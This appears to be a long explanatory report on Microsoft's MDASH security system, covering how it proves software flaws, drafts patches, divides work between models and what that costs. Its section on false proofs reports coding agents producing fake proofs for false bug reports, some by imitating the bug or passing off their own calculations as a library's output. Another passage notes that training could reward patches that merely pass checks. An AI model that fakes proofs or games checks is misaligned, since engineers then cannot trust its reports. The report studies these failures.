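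A sanitizer gives more detail than a bare crash. The system in *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) picks one that suits the suspected flaw and sends the result of each run back to the agent. For the guest list, AddressSanitizer would report that the program had read the guest's name after freeing that memory. That report is better evidence because it matches what the auditor described. A crash somewhere else might come from a different flaw and leave the original finding unproven.

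In the June experiments, the provers found inputs in three ways. Some reasoned from the code about what the input must contain, some used fuzzing, and others added instrumentation that exposed an important value inside the program, then adjusted the input based on how that value changed. In one task, which involved an audio format, only GPT-5.5-cyber succeeded. It found that the flaw appeared once a certain value exceeded 128 and searched for inputs that raised it, so it no longer had to work out the whole format.

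CLFS, the Windows logging component, checks the blocks of a log file before using them, so a carelessly built file may never reach the suspect code. Microsoft's plugin for CLFS contains the layout of the file on disk, the order of the checks and the states the component passes through in memory. Given a finding, the plugin can build a log file that passes the checks and reaches the suspected flaw. Microsoft says many CLFS findings look interesting until someone tries to build such a file, and it partly credits the plugin for MDASH's high recall on past CLFS flaws.

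MDASH still fails most often at proving, which accounted for 34 of its 52 failed CyberGym tasks. Many targets required complicated inputs such as fonts, PDFs or video, and the provers sometimes spent their time fuzzing without producing a file that the program accepted as valid. In other tasks, the program took too long to build or failed to build at all. Microsoft says proving is also the main bottleneck in real use, and it plans to reuse existing builds and sample inputs from OSS-Fuzz, a project that continuously fuzzes open-source software.

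A failed proof is only weak evidence that a finding is false. For example, the use-after-free in the Windows networking code does damage only if another part of the system frees the record during a short interval, so a prover could send the right packet many times without causing a crash.

### A calculation with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how the stages work together. Suppose the auditors produce 1,000 candidate findings, of which 50 are real. The debaters keep 90% of the real findings and reject 95% of the false ones. The provers then trigger 80% of the remaining real flaws and confirm none of the false findings. Precision is the share of findings that are real, and recall here is the share of the 50 real candidates that survive.

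| | Real | False | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the auditors | 50 | 950 | 5% | 100% |
| After the debate | 45 | about 48 | 48% | 90% |
| Proven | 36 | 0 | 100% | 72% |

Before the debate, an engineer would have to read about 20 findings for each real flaw. Afterward, the engineer would have to read about two, but the debate also discards five real flaws. Proving filters out the remaining 48 false findings but leaves nine real flaws unproven, so roughly one in six of the unproven findings is real. Microsoft says an unproven finding is in practice an entry on a triage backlog. If nobody works through the backlog, the nine flaws stay in the software.

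The result also depends on how many of the candidates are real. If only five of the 1,000 were real, the same debaters would leave four or five real findings and about 50 false ones, a precision of roughly 8%. This could easily happen in code that people have already searched thoroughly.

### False proofs

The most generous assumption in the calculation is that no false finding gets a proof. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AnyPoC* with 192 bug reports, half true and half false, about seven large programs, including Firefox and OpenSSL. They asked coding agents to prove each bug or say that they could not. For the false reports, Claude Code produced a supposed proof 96% of the time and Codex 85%.

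The paper's own system, AnyPoC, divides the job among an analyser, a generator and a checker. The analyser checks the report's claims against the code, then the generator builds a proof and runs it. The checker, which cannot see the generator's reasoning, runs the proof again in a fresh environment. With the same models as the two coding agents, AnyPoC rejected 85% of the false reports using Claude and 96% using Codex. The test favours AnyPoC somewhat, because it had already rejected half of the false reports in an earlier search. But it did about as well on the other half, which were reports that the projects' developers had received from people and turned down.

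AnyPoC costs about twice as much per report as a plain agent, so the researchers also ran Claude Code twice. The two runs together proved 56 of the 96 true bugs, while AnyPoC proved 62. People would have had to check 366 supposed proofs from Claude Code, but only 82 from AnyPoC.

These rates can replace the generous assumption in the calculation. If MDASH's provers "proved" false findings as often as the plain agents did, at least 40 of the 48 false findings would pass. Fewer than half of the proven findings would then be real, which is no better than before the prove stage. At AnyPoC's rates, between two and seven false findings would pass, and precision would be roughly 84% to 95%. Assuming that provers succeed on 80% of real flaws also looks optimistic, since AnyPoC did so on just under two-thirds. But the starting share of 5% is realistic for at least one system. In the search that supplied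 many of the test reports, 48 of 1,214 reports were true, or about 4%.

AnyPoC's analyser, which mostly reads code, made 72% of the rejections of false reports. This supports MDASH's choice to debate findings before trying to prove them, because most false reports never reach the proof stage, which takes more resources. The Codex version rejected more at this step than the Claude version, but it also rejected more true reports.

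A false proof can look convincing. Some of the agents Zhao and colleagues tested wrote a separate program that imitated the bug instead of running the real code. *PoC-Gym* (2026) found that many proofs for 20 known Java vulnerabilities seemed valid until the researchers traced which code had run. One of Agarwal's proofs, for the encryption library wolfSSL, reported a result of its own calculation as the library's.

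A sanitizer report from the real program rules out many of these tricks, as long as something other than the prover confirms that the report came from that program. Microsoft does not describe a separate agent that reruns MDASH's proofs. The CyberGym benchmark does rerun them, and some crashes that MDASH had produced on its own machines did not recur there, either because the program had been built differently or because MDASH had chosen the wrong target.

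### Harmless crashes and silent flaws

Even a genuine crash may not be a security problem. AddressSanitizer would give the same report about the guest list even if the organiser were the only person who could cancel bookings. Kim similarly distinguishes triggering a flaw from showing what an attacker gains from it, and FORGE Labs is now trying to automate the second step. AnyPoC's checker assesses whether a real user or attacker could create the situation in the proof, but developers still judged two of AnyPoC's proven bugs to be intended behaviour. MDASH's developer agent raises the same objection.

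Other flaws never cause a crash. If the guest list let any guest cancel another guest's booking, the program would still use its memory correctly, so AddressSanitizer would report nothing. Microsoft says MDASH builds triggering inputs only for types of flaw that allow it. Two of the 16 Windows flaws let an attacker bypass a security feature, and one of these let a local user turn off a cache of names without logging in. Microsoft does not explain how it confirmed either flaw.

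Such flaws need another kind of evidence. Zhao and colleagues found a bug in Firefox that made certain calculations slow but never wrong, and AnyPoC proved it by timing two almost identical loops, which took 165 and 5 milliseconds. *SmartPoC* (2025) adds checks to smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) to detect when a contract does something it should not. Experts agreed with more than 98% of the flaws confirmed this way. For the guest list, a check could compare the person cancelling with the name on the booking.

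But writing the check requires knowing the rule, and for an unfamiliar program the rule itself may be in dispute. In that case the debate is the last filter before a person reads the finding, and in the calculation above about half of the findings that pass it are false.

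## From a proven flaw to a tested patch

Once MDASH has proved a flaw, it has a description of the error, evidence from the code and an input that triggers it. Somebody still has to change the code, test the change and release it. Microsoft has described these steps in far less detail than the search for flaws.

### How much of the repair MDASH does

In May 2026, Microsoft called MDASH a "discovery and remediation system", but the last of the five stages it described was proving a flaw. In mid-June, Microsoft still listed sorting and fixing flaws at scale among its next steps. By late July, however, Kim had told Microsoft's interviewer that MDASH finds vulnerabilities in a repository and proposes fixes. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), the model card for a small security model released that month, lists patching among the MDASH tasks the model can do.

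So MDASH has probably been able to draft a patch since at least July. Microsoft has not explained which agent writes it, what information that agent receives, or whether the system reruns the proof on the repaired program. The drafting process Microsoft has described in detail uses other tools.

### The hand-over to GitHub and Defender

MDASH's findings appear in GitHub as code scanning alerts, in the same place engineers review each other's changes. They also go to Azure DevOps, Microsoft's other platform for building software, where a finding can block a build or open a task for the team that owns the code. Microsoft Defender also receives the findings and helps prioritize fixes.

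Suppose the guest-list program runs both on an office test machine and on a public website that stores guests' phone numbers. Both copies have the same flaw, but strangers can reach only the website. Microsoft says its link between Defender and GitHub adds context to an alert, including whether the program faces the internet and how sensitive its data is. This requires matching each running program to its source code, which Microsoft does with a registry. A team can then filter for the exposed flaws and assign a batch of them to GitHub's Copilot agent.

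GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes how an agent then reads the relevant files, writes a fix and reruns an analysis to check whether the alert has gone. If it hasn't, the agent tries again. It then opens a draft pull request, a proposed change that a developer reviews before it joins the main code. Writing the fix usually takes two to four minutes. GitHub introduced an earlier version of this service in *Assign code scanning alerts to Copilot for automated fixes in public preview* (2025), more than six months before Microsoft announced MDASH, so GitHub did not design the service around MDASH's proofs.

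The agent's check on its own patches may be a weakness. GitHub says in one place that the agent reruns "the original analysis" and in another that it reruns CodeQL. If CodeQL never reported the flaw, a clean CodeQL result after the patch is no evidence that the flaw is fixed. GitHub does not mention running a proof of concept, although that would be the most direct test available for an MDASH finding. In Azure DevOps, Microsoft added a button that drafts fixes for CodeQL alerts from supported rules (Microsoft, 2026), but it is unclear whether MDASH findings get the button too.

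### MDASH in Windows development

Microsoft's developers use MDASH before and after they release code. Kim says any full-time employee can start a scan from a laptop. Windows developers found that MDASH helped them discover vulnerabilities much faster, and began adding it to their build pipelines, the automated systems that compile and test changes. MDASH now scans some releases before they ship. A flaw caught at that point takes much less work to fix, because no customer has to install anything.

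Code that customers already have goes through a longer process, which Microsoft describes in *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026). The Windows division runs MDASH on its own cloud infrastructure and uses a separate set of Windows-specific provers after the debate. Only the highest-confidence findings reach the engineers, and Microsoft does not say what happens to a real flaw that the provers fail to trigger.

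AI tools then help an engineer understand the failure and draft candidate fixes that match the surrounding code. They also look for related flaws elsewhere and choose the regression tests (checks that existing features still work) that the change is most likely to affect. Microsoft credits this help to "AI" and does not name MDASH. The company was still investing in a system that would generate and validate whole fixes, with people reviewing the code.

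After review, the fix goes through broader compatibility and reliability tests, some of them in Microsoft's Security Update Validation Program, and then ships in a monthly security update. If a change causes problems on customers' machines, Microsoft can reverse it without making them uninstall the whole update.

Microsoft wants to speed up patching because it has so many vulnerabilities to fix. In November 2026 it fixed 1,093, bringing the year's total to more than 5,100, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). A year earlier, it averaged about 100 a month. Microsoft partly credits AI for finding and fixing so many, but the totals include flaws found by any method, and MDASH's share is unknown.

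### What a good patch has to do

The patched program must build, the proof of concept must no longer trigger the flaw, and the project's existing tests must still pass. These requirements are easy to check automatically. It is harder to establish that the patch removes the cause of the flaw and adds no new flaws.

The guest list shows how a bad patch can pass the easy checks. Suppose the prover happened to use a cancellation note of 5,000 characters, and the agent writing the patch assumed that the length was the problem:

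```c
free(g);
if (note != NULL && strlen(note) <= 200)  /* ignore long notes */
    log_note(g->name, note);              /* still reads freed memory */
```

The program builds, and the 5,000-character note no longer triggers the sanitizer. The existing tests also pass, as long as none of them sends a long note and checks the log. But a guest who cancels with the note "Sorry" still makes the program read memory it has freed.

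Other patches fail in different ways:

| Patch | Stops the original PoC | Removes the use-after-free | Still logs every note | Adds no new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore long notes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Delete the logging | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Delete the call to `free` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Log the note, then free the record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Deleting the call to `free` would cause a memory leak, because the program would never release the memory used for guests who cancel. Somebody could book and cancel repeatedly until the server ran out of memory. One of the 16 Windows flaws was a memory leak in IKEEXT, and Microsoft classed it as a denial-of-service vulnerability.

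The same kind of mistake was possible with IKEEXT's double free. If a patch had only skipped the second release, the service would still have read the block after the first release. Microsoft added a deep copy, which removed the cause of both errors. It also fixed the function that renews keys, which a proof of concept for the first function might never have run.

An incomplete patch can even help attackers. They can compare the code before and after an update, as STAR Labs did for IKEEXT, to see where to look for any part of the flaw that remains.

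### How often AI patches fail

Microsoft's main accounts of MDASH from May to July 2026 give no success rate for its patches. The model card for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash says the evaluation focused partly on fixing flaws but reports no separate result for that. The nearest figure is a score of 0.651 on CRSBench, a benchmark for systems that handle the whole process. The label beside it, "POV=1200", suggests the score counts proofs of vulnerability, not patches. The card tells developers to review and test the model's output.

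Independent research gives a rough idea of what to expect. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, tested AI patches for 112 past bugs in 84 open-source projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. They checked that each patched program built, ran the proof of concept ten times and ran the project's existing tests. They then added the test that the project's developers had written for their own fix, which usually checks that nearby inputs behave as intended. The same agent software ran three Claude models:

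| Model | PoC no longer works | Existing tests pass | Developers' test passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Even with Opus 4.7, about one in three of the patches that stopped the proof of concept failed the developers' test. The existing tests caught few of these failures, since nearly every patch passed them. Patches passed the developers' test more often with each newer model, and stronger models have come out since, so current failure rates may be lower.

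A patch can remove the vulnerability and still fail the developers' test. One of the bugs was in PHP's `range()` function, which produces a list of numbers or letters and crashed when given certain mixtures of types. The developers' patch made the function handle mixtures properly. A more defensive patch would reject them, including a number paired with a numeral in quotation marks, which PHP is supposed to accept. Both patches stop the crash and pass the old tests, but the second would break programs that use such pairs. The one-in-three figure therefore includes some patches that remove the vulnerability but break something else. A patch like that would still be a serious failure in Windows, because so many other programs depend on its behaviour.

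Le and colleagues also tested, using Sonnet 4.0, whether giving the agent the proof of concept improved its patches. For the 62 Go bugs, where the proof was a short readable program, the share of patches that stopped the proof from working rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share that passed the developers' test rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. For the 25 C and C++ bugs, where the proof was usually an opaque input file, neither share changed. The agents already had a sanitizer report showing where those programs crashed, so the file probably added little information. MDASH's provers also produce inputs such as files and packets for C and C++ code, so their proofs may be more useful for testing a patch than for writing one.

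Tests on old bugs can also overstate an agent's ability. In a separate run with web search on, Claude Code looked up the published fix for a bug, followed it and passed every test. The researchers turned web search off in their standard set-up for this reason. When MDASH has just found a flaw, an agent repairing it has no published fix to copy.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of flaws in applications built around language models, also found patches that were too narrow and patches that were too broad. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed only the security tests or only the tests of normal function. One patch blocked database queries containing dangerous keywords, but also blocked harmless queries that used a name such as "attach". Another made a chatbot's messages safe on the usual path through the code but missed messages that took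 a shorter path. The 72.3% figure may not apply to memory errors in Windows, where the code and the repairs are very different.

### Testing patches against exploits

Kim wants to test patches more rigorously with exploits, which are attacks that use a flaw to achieve something such as taking control of the program. At the time of the July interview, MDASH still went no further than proving a flaw, but FORGE Labs was working on generating exploits. The system would apply a patch and rerun the exploit to see whether the patch prevents the attack. Kim called this a "very objective" way to measure whether a patch is valid, and hopes it will make automated repair possible from start to finish. Kim described the work as unfinished and gave no results.

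In the guest list, an exploit would need to get attacker-chosen data into the freed memory before the program read it, not just send a note and wait for a sanitizer report. An exploit that used a short note would expose the bad patch, which ignores only long notes, but the patch would pass again if the exploit used a long one. A stronger test would let the exploit-writing agent read the patch and look for a way around it, though Kim did not say whether the system would do this.

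A patch might also stop an exploit by blocking one step of the attack, while leaving the original error for a different attack to use. The patch that deletes the logging would stop every exploit for this flaw, so the system would still need ordinary tests to detect that the notes were missing.

The test also depends on how well the system writes exploits, because a poor exploit may fail even against a faulty patch. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, run on its own, scored zero in all three categories of ExploitGym, an exploit-writing benchmark that covers operating-system kernels, ordinary programs and browsers. Microsoft trained the model to avoid offensive tasks, which may partly explain the scores. For now, MDASH would probably have to use one of its larger models to write the exploits.

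## Which model does which job, and what that costs

A scan can call a language model thousands of times. If auditors produce 1,000 candidate findings, and two opposing agents debate each one with an opening argument and one reply apiece, the debates alone take 4,000 calls. Sending every call to the most capable model would be expensive, so MDASH gives different jobs to different models.

### The models before July 2026

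When Microsoft announced MDASH in May, the system used a panel of models in three roles. A leading model did the heavy reasoning. Cheaper distilled models, which are trained to imitate a larger model's answers, handled the high-volume passes of the debate. A second leading model served as an independent counterpoint. The outside overview *MDASH* notes that the system treats disagreement between models as a signal, and that Microsoft did not disclose which models filled the roles.

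If two models disagree about a finding, at least one of them is probably wrong about the code, so the finding is worth checking further. MDASH can save money by skipping that extra check when the models agree.

In July, Suleyman and Gallot said Microsoft's best existing configuration used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex. They did not say which model did which job, though the mini model is the obvious candidate for the high-volume work. All three come from OpenAI, so a counterpoint model chosen from them may well make the same mistakes as the first model.

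### A model with 137 billion parameters that uses 5 billion at a time

MAI-Cyber-1-Flash took over most of this work in July. Microsoft's model card lists 137 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), of which 5 billion are active. The card also includes the description "a 5B parameter model", which counts only the active parameters.

The difference comes from a design called a sparse mixture of experts. Some layers of the model contain many separate blocks of parameters, known as experts. For each token, a small component in the layer picks a few experts to use, and these may change from one token to the next. The model therefore uses about 3.6% of its 137 billion parameters on any one token.

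This reduces calculation. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so this one needs roughly 10 billion operations per token, compared with 274 billion if it used all its parameters. It does not reduce memory in the same way, because any expert may be needed next. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 137 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on a standard Nvidia H100 chip. Suleyman (2026) says in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* that Microsoft runs it on H100s, presumably several at a time. That helps with cost because the H100 is an older chip, and Microsoft can keep its newest chips for other models.

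The model can process 256,000 tokens at once, which Tellier and Vincent estimate is about 0.9 megabytes of code. The model therefore still depends on the prepare stage to select its input.

### How Microsoft trained it

Microsoft built MAI-Cyber-1-Flash by fine-tuning a coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, which was itself based on a general reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a narrower set of tasks. Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* describes the coding model as meant for fast, cheap help with everyday programming, including work by agents in real repositories. It has the same size and context length as MAI-Cyber-1-Flash.

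The added tasks closely follow MDASH's own pipeline. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) lists preparing a repository, scanning it for vulnerabilities, generating proofs of concept and repairing flaws. Microsoft used AI to generate many of the tasks because good examples labelled by people are scarce.

Microsoft also used reinforcement learning in executable security environments. In this training, the model works on a program that it can build and run, software scores the result, and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. For the guest list, the model might get a reward for an input that makes AddressSanitizer report the use-after-free. For a repair, it might get one if the same input no longer triggers a report and the existing tests still pass. Microsoft has not published its scoring rules. They matter because the bad patch that ignores long notes would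 get the full reward in the repair example, so training could teach a model to write patches that merely pass the checks.

Suleyman and Gallot call Microsoft's data its "deepest advantage", citing trillions of security signals a day and a long record of real exploits and repairs. How much of this data reached the model is unclear. Microsoft's data summary lists public datasets, licensed and other private data, crawled web pages, synthetic data, and prompts from GitHub Copilot users who had not opted out. Microsoft says it used no other sources. The list does not mention the security signals or the results of earlier MDASH scans. Microsoft may have used either to design the synthetic tasks, but the summary doesn't establish that.

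Suleyman and Gallot also describe security as a "live reinforcement learning loop", in which Microsoft learns from what defenders do and what happens next. But Microsoft says it does not train the released model on new data while customers use it, so any lessons can only go into a later version.

### What the model can do alone

For most of its tests, Microsoft ran the model by itself with a simple harness that let it use a terminal. These are the results on the model card:

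| Benchmark | What it tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CVEBench | Exploiting known flaws in web applications | 0.314 |
| CyberSecEval4 | Threat intelligence | 0.553 |
| CyberSecEval4 | Malware analysis | 0.33 |
| CRSBench | The full process of finding and repairing flaws | 0.651 |
| ExploitGym | Writing exploits for kernels, ordinary programs and browsers | 0 in all three |

The card gives no scores for other models in the same harness, so the table does not show whether 0.314 is good for a model of this size. The results are also weak evidence of how well MDASH as a whole performs, because there the model is supported by other agents, better tools and a larger model.

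The zeros on ExploitGym may mean that the model refused the tasks, since Microsoft trained it to avoid offensive work and tested the version with this training. The model may also have tried and failed, or the simple harness may have kept it from finishing attacks it could have completed with better tools. Microsoft does not say how many tasks it ran or how many the model refused.

Refusals are unlikely to be the only cause, because CVEBench also requires exploits and the model had some success on it. But an exploit for a web application can be much simpler than one for an operating-system kernel, which often has to get past several layers of defence. The safety training may also have affected the two kinds of task differently. Microsoft could settle the question by publishing the number of refusals or by testing the same model before its safety training.

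The number of attempts matters too. If a model fails all 30 independent tasks it attempts, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 10%. After 300 failures with no successes, that upper limit falls to about 1%.

Whatever the cause of the zeros, the model may still be able to find and trigger flaws, and MDASH's provers do not have to do more than that.

### Which tasks go to GPT-5.4

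MDASH sends its hardest tasks to GPT-5.4. David Weston, Microsoft's corporate vice president of AI security, told Axios that the company built the small model to handle most of the analysis so that scanning large repositories would cost less. Microsoft has not explained how MDASH identifies a hard task.

One method would be to assign a model to each agent in advance. The auditor for simple memory errors might always use the small model, and the prover for video files might always use GPT-5.4. Another would be to try the small model first and pass the task to the large model if it fails. Suppose a task costs $1 with the large model and $0.10 with the small one, and 10 of 100 tasks are too hard for the small model. Assigning every task correctly in advance would cost $19. Trying the small model first on every task would cost $20, because the 10 failed attempts would add only $1.

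Unnoticed failures are a bigger concern. If a prover fails to cause a crash, the system can pass the task to a stronger model. But an auditor that misses a flaw reports nothing, just as it should when the code is sound. It could miss a flaw like IKEEXT's double free, which spans six files, without any sign that the task was hard. A cautious design would have the larger model check some of the code that appears clean, but Microsoft does not say whether MDASH does this.

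Microsoft has given several figures for how much the small model does:

- The model card reports that it replaced 80% of the existing models in MDASH.
- Suleyman and Gallot say that it can handle "up to 90% of all tasks". Suleyman spoke at the launch of up to 90% of queries, according to CBINEWS's *微软AI安全新方案* (2026).
- Weston told Axios that it performs roughly 95% of MDASH's work.

These figures can all be true because they measure different things. The 80% presumably refers to the places in the system where an agent calls a model. It cannot refer to the three OpenAI models, since 80% of three is 2.4. If there were 100 such places and Microsoft switched 80 of them to the new model, including those used by the busiest agents, the new model could easily handle 900 of every 1,000 tasks.

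The 95% is harder to interpret because "work" could mean tasks, calls, tokens or computing time. If it meant tokens, and the small model handled 90% of the tasks, each hard task would use only about half as many tokens as an easy one, which seems unlikely because hard tasks usually take more reading and attempts. Weston may simply have been rounding generously. "Up to 90%" is also a maximum, so MDASH might send far more than 10% of tasks to GPT-5.4 when a codebase is full of difficult file formats.

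None of the figures is a share of the cost, and none measures how much MDASH depends on OpenAI, a dependence noted in the headline of The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash but still depends on OpenAI*. GPT-5.4 still handles the tasks Microsoft considers exceptionally hard, which may involve many of the most serious flaws. Suleyman argues that companies should be able to replace every model in a system, because any of them could become unavailable after a security incident, a policy dispute or a geopolitical change. MDASH's harness makes replacing a model easier, but Microsoft would still need one that could do the hard tasks as well as GPT-5.4.

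The new arrangement might improve the debate. Microsoft trained the small model itself, so its mistakes may overlap less with GPT-5.4's than another OpenAI model's would. The two models aren't fully independent, however, because Microsoft used GPT-4o and GPT-5 to label and describe some of the small model's training data.

### Half the cost of what?

Suleyman and Gallot promise "world-class security at half the cost" in their headline, and in their opening paragraph they compare the cost with that of "leading models". Microsoft repeats this comparison on its product page. Two days after the launch, Suleyman wrote that the system had beaten Anthropic's Mythos on CyberGym "at 50% of the cost", which a reader could easily take to mean half the cost of Mythos.

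Further down, Suleyman and Gallot say the baseline for the 50% figure is Microsoft's earlier configuration of MDASH with the three OpenAI models. They publish no cost for Mythos or any other company's system, so the saving compared with a system that uses Mythos for everything could be well above 50% or below it. They updated their post in August to clarify the benchmark scores but did not change the wording about cost.

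The comparison with the earlier configuration is still useful because the harness stayed roughly the same while the models changed. It suggests that the change lowered cost more than it improved the detection rate, since MDASH scored slightly higher on CyberGym in June with the older models.

Some arithmetic shows what a 50% saving implies. Let *h* be the share of the old bill that came from the hard tasks, which GPT-5.4 still does at the same cost. Let *r* be the new model's cost as a fraction of what it replaced. If the old bill was 1, the new bill is:

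*h* + (1 − *h*)*r*

Suppose the new model costs a tenth as much as the models it replaced, so *r* is 0.1. For the new bill to be half the old one, *h* must be about 0.44, which means the hard tasks would have made up 44% of the old bill, even if they were only 10% of the tasks. That is plausible if a hard task costs about seven times as much as an easy one.

Microsoft has disclosed neither *h* nor *r*, and many combinations give the same saving:

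| New model's cost compared with what it replaced (*r*) | Hard tasks' share of the old bill (*h*) | Hard tasks' share of the new bill |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 95% |
| 10% | 44% | 89% |
| 25% | 33% | 67% |
| 40% | 17% | 33% |

The lower rows are possible because the old configuration already included a cheap model, GPT-5.4 mini. If it did much of the routine work, replacing it would have saved less than replacing GPT-5.4. If the hard tasks made up 10% of the old bill, matching their share of the tasks, *r* would be about 0.44, so the new model would cost a little less than half as much as what it replaced.

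The saving also depends on how difficult the customer's code is. If *r* is still 0.1 but hard tasks made up 70% of the old bill, the new bill would be 0.73 times the old one, a saving of 27%. With simpler code, the saving could be well above 50%.

The formula assumes that the new model needs as many calls as the old ones did and creates no extra work for GPT-5.4. If the new model reported twice as many false findings, the debaters and provers would have more to check, which would reduce the saving. Microsoft's figure may already include such effects, but the company has not said how it measured the cost.

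In its launch material for the model, Microsoft also leaves out the number of tokens in a scan, the number of calls to each model, the amount of code scanned and the price of a scan. It doesn't say whether "cost" means the list price of the tokens or its own spending on chips and electricity. The definition could affect the comparison a lot, because Microsoft runs its own model at cost but may have to pay for OpenAI's. Customers save money only if Microsoft passes the reduction on. DARPA did publish an average dollar cost per task for its contest, although a contest task differs from a scan of a company's code.

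### MAI Cyber 2 Flash

Microsoft announced a successor on 17 November 2026. TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026) reports that the new model has a context window of one million tokens, four times that of MAI Cyber 1.1 Flash, an intermediate version. An agent tracing a flaw across many files could therefore keep more of them in context. Microsoft plans to offer the new model only in its own security products. From mid-December, it is due to replace the existing model automatically in MDASH's "MAI profile" for eligible customers.

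Microsoft AI says the model beats the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on CyberGym-E2E "at less than 2% of the cost per task". TrustList gives the list prices behind Microsoft's cost comparison, in dollars per million tokens. It does not name the larger model, but this is presumably GPT-6 Astra:

| | MAI Cyber 2 Flash | Larger model on Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.10 | $10 |
| Cached input | $0.01 | $1 |
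| Output | $0.50 | $50 |

Cached input is text the model has recently processed and does not have to process again in full. If an agent sends the same source file with every request, the file costs the full price the first time and the lower price after that.

Every price in the first column is 1% of the price beside it. For example, a task that needs 500,000 tokens of new input, 1.5 million of cached input and 100,000 of output would cost about $0.12 with Microsoft's model and $11.50 with the larger one. This comparison assumes that both models use the same number of tokens. If Microsoft's model cost just under 2% as much per task, it would be using almost twice as many tokens.

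That would fit another detail in TrustList's account, that the larger model ran with half the reasoning budget (the allowance for working through a problem). The full budget would probably have raised its cost, making Microsoft's model look even cheaper. But it might also have raised the larger model's success rate, which was only slightly lower than that of Microsoft's model, so the claim about cost is safer than the claim about quality.

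Microsoft does not sell the model separately, so no customer can buy tokens at $0.10 per million, and Microsoft can choose a list price that makes the comparison look good. TrustList points out that the figures describe the cost of running an evaluation, not what customers pay. It adds that one customer reported 20% better token efficiency than with several older rival models, a much smaller difference than the hundredfold gap in price.

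MDASH's bill may not fall much even if the new model is as cheap as the list prices suggest. In the earlier example, the hard tasks cost 0.44 and the small model's work brought the total to 0.5. If the new model cost a fifth as much as its predecessor, the total would fall only to about 0.46, because GPT-5.4 would still account for nearly all of it. If the new model could also do half of the hard tasks at the same low cost, the total would fall to about 0.24. Its results on CyberGym-E2E suggest that it might be capable of this, but those are benchmark results, and Microsoft did not say in its November summary how MDASH will divide the work.

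Cheaper tokens could also change how much code a company scans. Suppose a repository contains 350 megabytes of code, or about 100 million tokens, and 100 specialists each read all of it once. They would read 10 billion tokens, which would cost $100,000 at the larger model's input price and $1,000 at the new model's. A real scan would cost less if MDASH skips irrelevant code and agents, but more because the agents also write output and reread some files. Still, a company might pay $1,000 for a full scan before every release, but $100,000 only once a year.

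### Cost per confirmed flaw

A customer choosing between systems needs to know the average cost of finding a real flaw. This is the total cost of scanning and checking the findings, divided by the number of distinct flaws that engineers confirm. A supposed proof of a flaw should not count until someone has checked it.

Consider three configurations scanning the same code, with invented numbers. An engineer takes two hours to check each finding, at $100 an hour:

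| | Old models | Cheaper models, same results | Cheaper models, worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model bill | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Findings to check | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Cost of checking | $8,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| Total | $18,000 | $13,000 | $17,000 |
| Confirmed flaws | 36 | 36 | 30 |
| Cost per confirmed flaw | $500 | $361 | $567 |

In the second column, halving the model bill lowers the cost per flaw by only 28%, because the engineers' time costs the same as before. In the third column, the cheaper models report more false findings and miss six of the real flaws, so each confirmed flaw costs more than it did with the old models. Going back to the old models would cost this customer $1,000 more and find six more flaws, at about $167 each, which would be well worth paying if even one of them let an outsider take over a server.

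The average also changes over time. Once the customer has fixed the first 36 flaws, another scan might cost the same $5,000 and produce only five findings, of which three are real. If checking them cost $1,000, each confirmed flaw would now cost $2,000, even though the system was no worse. A fair comparison therefore requires running the competing systems on the same version of the code, before anyone fixes the flaws either one found.

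## Who may run MDASH and what limits its misuse

A confirmed flaw is useful to an attacker as well as to the program's owner. MDASH finds, checks and triggers flaws, and an attacker would want to do the same things in the same order. Microsoft acknowledges in its model card for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash that security capabilities can be "inherently dual-use", and that finding and verifying vulnerabilities is dangerous when criminals do it.

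An owner who learns of 36 flaws from MDASH has to fix all of them, while an attacker may need only one. But the attacker would still have to write an exploit, because MDASH triggers flaws without writing exploits for them.

The results of a scan are also worth stealing. According to Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), attackers can exploit vulnerabilities within hours, while organisations often need days or weeks to install a patch. A thief with an MDASH report could start before a patch existed. If MDASH proved a Windows flaw just after one Patch Tuesday, customers would normally wait at least a month for the fix. The unproven findings would have some value too, because a patient attacker could work through them to find the real ones, which were about one in six in the earlier calculation with invented numbers.

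### Who has access

Microsoft chose the customers for the private preview of May 2026, according to InfoQ (2026). When it widened the preview in June, Microsoft told interested customers to contact their account representative but did not say what made an organisation eligible. The consulting firm Accenture took part as one of a select group of security partners. On 30 June, Microsoft (2026) was still inviting customers to join a "private preview".

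According to MeriTalk, MDASH works as a code scanner within Microsoft Defender in the US government cloud, which it reached in September. Access is again limited to selected government customers and authorised partners. *Microsoft Brings 100+ Agent AI Security Scanner to Azure Government Partners* (Gonzales, 2026) emphasises the partners' early role.

Microsoft restricts MAI-Cyber-1-Flash further, offering it only to selected MDASH customers after review and approval. An organisation could therefore be in the MDASH preview and still have to run its scans with other models. Microsoft has not said whether the review covers the customer's identity, its past conduct or the code it plans to scan.

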